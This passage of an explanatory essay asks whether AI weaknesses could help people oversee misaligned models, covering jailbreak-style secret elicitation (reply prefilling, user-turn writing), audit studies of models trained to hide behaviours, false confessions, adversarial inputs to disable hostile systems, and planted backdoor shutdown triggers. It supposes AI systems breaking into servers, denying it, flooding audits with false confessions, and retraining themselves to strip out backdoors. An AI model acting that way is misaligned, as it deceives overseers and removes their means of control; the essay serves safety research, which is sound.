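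Reversing the internal state shows that the model clearly represents the difference between two kinds of behaviour, which is some evidence that it did learn the distinction its developers wanted. Leike accepts in *Alignment is not solved* that a model's behaviour is easy to worsen as well as to improve, and that an evil version of Claude, just as smart and capable of acting, would be pretty easy to make. Whoever made it would need to be able to retrain the model, which is a good reason to guard the weights closely, but a model with excellent values could be retrained in the same way.

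## Whether people could use an AI's weaknesses against it

If developers failed to give an AI system good aims, its fragility might help them. An AI safety researcher made this case in reply to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a post in which Gleave and McLean warned about fragile overseers. The researcher argued that people can use adversarial examples as a weapon against AI systems, and that solving adversarial robustness would let those systems protect themselves.

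People might use adversarial attacks to make a deceptive model reveal what it is hiding, or to disable a system that had escaped their control. Developers might also make their models robust to most attacks but leave in a few secret weaknesses. Most of the experimental evidence is about extracting secrets.

### Getting a model to reveal what it hides

Suppose a programming agent has broken into one of its developer's servers and denies it when asked. A tester might get the truth by jailbreaking it, because training a model to deny something, like training it to refuse, may not remove the information. A model that acts on a secret must also represent it somewhere in its calculations, so a tester with access to the weights might find it.

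This works only if the model has the information. A language model's weights don't normally change while it works, so if one copy of an agent carried out a break-in, a fresh copy would have no information about it unless it could read the first copy's records. Testers would have to question the copy that did it, or look for things that training had put into the weights, such as an aim or a habit.

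Researchers study this with models whose secrets they already know. Marks and others (2025) trained a model to have an objective and conceal it, then used an "auditing game" to test ways of finding it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) adapted the game to three kinds of secret. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another obeyed a coded instruction in its prompt and refused to reveal what the instruction said. A third gave advice suited to one gender while denying that it had any information about the user's gender. A smaller language model then got five guesses at the coded instruction and one at each of the other secrets.

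Two methods worked best. In one, the tester writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. In the other, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, because training to keep a secret may affect only what the model writes as the assistant. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the coded instruction and the user's gender, though a random guess at the gender would be right half the time. Almost no method revealed the secret word when testers asked for it directly, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English. Asking in another language worked notably better.

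Tools that read the model's activations also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret in its calculation, which leaves little for the tools to find. Artificial secrets can also make such tools look better than they are. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained some of their models with too little unrelated conversation, which made the tools unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

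### Models trained not to confess

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers used software to extract confessions and trained the models not to give them. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

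With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. The tool used another language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it, where the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time with this tool. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confession. A system that had learned to hide something under repeated inspection might be more like these harder cases.

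In both studies, researchers had planted the secrets. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues instead tested open-weight models that Chinese companies train to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026). The models often give false answers on these subjects but occasionally give true ones, so they must contain some of the facts. The researchers asked 90 questions ten times each and checked the pooled replies against more than 1,500 facts.

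A Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights revealed 26% of the facts about censored subjects under ordinary questioning, and 73% after further training on general examples of honesty. None of the examples covered those subjects, so the model must already have contained the facts. Two methods that don't require access to the weights also worked well, including on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. One is to give the model a plain text to continue, in which an unbiased AI is about to answer. The other is to put 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt.

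Even unrelated conversations in the prompt made the answers more honest, so the method may work partly by disrupting the censorship, whatever the examples contain. But having the model write the user's next message, which had worked well in 2025, made the answers worse. No method removed all the falsehoods. Casademunt and colleagues also favored questions that the models already sometimes answered truthfully.

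The table shows what the tester had to be able to do. The studies measure success differently, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

| Study | What the tester could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues | Start the model's reply, or have it write the user's message | Over 90% for two of three kinds of secret |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat normally | 35.5% of runs |
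| Sheshadri and colleagues | Generate many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Push the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% of runs |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Chat normally, ten times per question | 26% of facts |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Retrain the model | 73% of facts |

More access did not always help: pushing the model's internal state towards honesty worked less well than chat alone. But users of an ordinary chat window can't write the start of the model's reply or leave the chat format, while developers and anyone who has downloaded the weights can do both. Before a model's release, outside auditors can generally only send it inputs and read its outputs, according to Cywiński and colleagues.

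### How far persistence helps

A tester can ask many times. Suppose each prompt has an independent 2% chance of making a model disclose its secret. The chance of at least one disclosure in 200 prompts is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

A model that keeps its secret 98% of the time would therefore almost certainly reveal it in an afternoon of automated questioning. The tester has to catch the deceptive system only once, an advantage that attackers usually have.

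However, the prompts are unlikely to be independent. If a model has learned to deny something in every conversation that looks like an interrogation, questioning it 200 times is little better than questioning it once. In *AuditBench*, the agent with ordinary chat found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

If a model has one of these two behaviours, and each is equally likely, the average success rate is about 60%. If every run had an independent 60% chance of success, five runs would all fail only 1% of the time. But if each behaviour keeps its own success rate, five runs will all fail about 11% of the time, almost always because the model has the behaviour that is harder to find.

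When the agent could also read transcripts from Petri, a tool that puts a model through prepared scenarios, it found the habit of deferring to users in 41 runs instead of 17, but the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 instead of 60. A tester who ran the agent both with and without the transcripts would be less likely to miss either behaviour than one who ran it the same way twice.

### Why a confession has to be checkable

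Models also confess to things they haven't done. Casademunt and colleagues asked models whether their last answer contained anything inaccurate or biased. The smaller Qwen3 model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. A language model produces likely text, and a reply that begins "My secret is:" is likely to continue with a secret whether or not the model has one.

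A confession is weaker evidence of guilt when it comes after many prompts. Suppose a guilty model confesses to a break-in in response to 2% of prompts, and an innocent one makes up the same confession in response to 1%. If the two are equally likely at the start, a confession on a single prompt should raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 67%. But over 200 prompts, the guilty model has a 98% chance of confessing at least once, and the innocent one has an 87% chance. Learning only that the model confessed at some point should then raise the probability of guilt from 50% to about 53%.

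A confession is much more useful if someone can check it. If the agent gives the password to a hidden account on the server, the developer's staff can try it, and an innocent model would be very unlikely to make up a working password. The number of false confessions that came first then doesn't matter, as long as checking them takes little effort.

Aims are harder to check than actions. If a model says it wants to deceive its developers, they cannot confirm this from server logs. Testers could put the model in a situation where that aim would change its behaviour, but it might behave well because it recognised the test. Sheshadri and colleagues could check their agent's guesses because they had planted the answers. A real auditor would have to investigate each of ten suspicions, most of them probably wrong. A deceptive system could also add to this work by making false confessions, or try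 to end the investigation by admitting something minor.

Asking a model to judge whether an answer is true, instead of asking it to confess to lying, may help testers find false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answers as if another model had written them, it identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Testers could use these judgements to decide with little effort which answers to investigate, though a system that was trying to deceive them might give false judgements too.

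### Disabling a hostile system

If a hostile system runs on its developer's computers, the developer can usually switch it off. An adversarial attack matters more when nobody can switch the system off, for example because copies are running on stolen servers or it controls weapons. The attacker would want an input that makes the system stop, misjudge its surroundings or obey someone it would otherwise ignore.

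KataGo's defeat is encouraging because a much weaker program beat a superhuman one. But the Go researchers had several advantages that people fighting a hostile AI might not have.

| What the attack needs | Go researchers | People facing a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the system | Could run KataGo's network on any position | Might have only an old copy of the weights |
| Time to search | Could play as many games as they could afford | Might have days or hours |
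| A way to measure progress | Every game had a clear result | Might not see how the system responds |
| A way to deliver the attack | KataGo had to respond to every move | The system might ignore or filter their messages |
| A flaw that lasts | KataGo stayed fixed while they searched | The system might retrain itself |

People could search an old copy of the hostile system's weights for weaknesses without alerting the system. But if the system had changed since the copy was made, some of those weaknesses might be gone. The ring attack rarely beat other Go programs until people who understood it adapted it by hand, so an attack that people understand may keep working longer than one that exists only as a string of gibberish.

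Searching for an AI's weaknesses also takes time and computing power. If an attack on a leading language model took as large a share of the training computation as the ring attack did, it would require an enormous amount of computation, though many jailbreaks have taken far less. If a hostile system could do serious damage within hours, people would need to have found its weaknesses beforehand, while it still appeared harmless.

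When a company finds a serious jailbreak, it normally fixes the flaw, because criminals could use it too. Leaving the flaw in place, so that the company could use it if the model ever turned hostile, would expose customers to a known danger.

If the system had made many copies of itself, an input that disabled one would probably disable the others, because they would share the same weights and so the same weaknesses. But using the input once could reveal the attack, and the copies could warn one another as quickly as the agents that broke into Hugging Face shared their discoveries.

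Adversarial camouflage is a more limited way to use an AI's weaknesses against it. The researcher who proposed the broader idea suggests that armies should probably consider patterns that fool several vision models at once, because people already use such models to choose military targets. But the researcher thinks defeating a robot army this way is implausible. A pattern on a vehicle's roof would not fool a heat sensor or radar, and its designers would have to guess which networks the enemy used.

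### Leaving a secret weakness in place

Developers could deliberately build in a flaw instead of hoping to find one in time. They would make a model robust to ordinary attacks but train it to stop working, or to answer truthfully, when it received a secret input called a backdoor trigger. They could choose the trigger from so many possibilities that nobody could find it by guessing. If the trigger were a random 128-bit number, someone making a trillion guesses a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every possibility.

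The system would have to recognise the trigger without containing a readable copy of it. Password systems do something similar by storing a scrambled version of each password that is practically impossible to unscramble. Gleave suggests that developers might be able to build adversarial backdoors that are as hard to find as a cryptographic key. But a system with access to its own weights could get around the backdoor without finding the trigger, either by retraining itself until the backdoor stopped working or by altering any long string of random digits in its inputs.

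Simple retraining may not remove a backdoor. Cywiński and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and others (2024) trained models whose deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training. A backdoor that the developers wanted to keep might also persist. But a system that suspected it had one could choose training designed to remove it, then use whatever it had learned about its developers' methods to test whether the backdoor was gone.

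The developers would also have to keep the trigger secret from the system while using AI for much of their research and programming. Anyone else who learned a shutdown trigger could disable every copy of the model, including those running hospitals or power stations, so it would be a valuable target for a hostile state. A trigger that unlocked full obedience would be more dangerous, because whoever held it would control the system.

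### Whether a capable system would repair itself

Gleave accepts that weaknesses can be desirable in a system that people need to test or control, even though they are dangerous in its overseers. However, he expects them to be useful only for a short period, when the system is capable and deceptive enough that people need to exploit its weaknesses but not yet capable enough to have removed them. If there is a practical way to make AI robust, he expects very capable systems to find it and eventually use it on themselves.

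The researcher who proposed using AI exploits as a weapon thinks they would matter most once systems can train themselves without people's consent. The objection is strongest in that case, because such a system can also train against known attacks. It might not even need to know which attacks people had prepared, since it could attack copies of itself and learn from the results, much as the Go researchers did in their nine rounds of attack and defence.

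Those nine rounds also give a reason to doubt that an AI could repair itself quickly, since new attackers could still beat KataGo afterwards. If very capable systems were similarly hard to repair, people could keep finding weaknesses in them. They would need access to each new version, though, which a hostile system would have strong reason to refuse.

Even a short period in which jailbreaks work could be valuable for testing. If a jailbreak made a model reveal a real break-in before its release, the developer could withhold the model and look for the same problem in others. Later systems might resist the technique, but people would already have been warned.

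The researcher who called adversarial examples a weapon still thinks that solving robustness would probably do more good than harm, and doubts that fragility offers especially strong protection against a misaligned AI. Criminals, hostile states and other AI systems could exploit the same weaknesses. Gleave suggests that a fragile system might be acceptable on a computer cut off from outside networks, where it would help its developers build a more robust and better-aligned successor. Outsiders could not easily reach it there, and its developers could still use its weaknesses to test for anything it was hiding.
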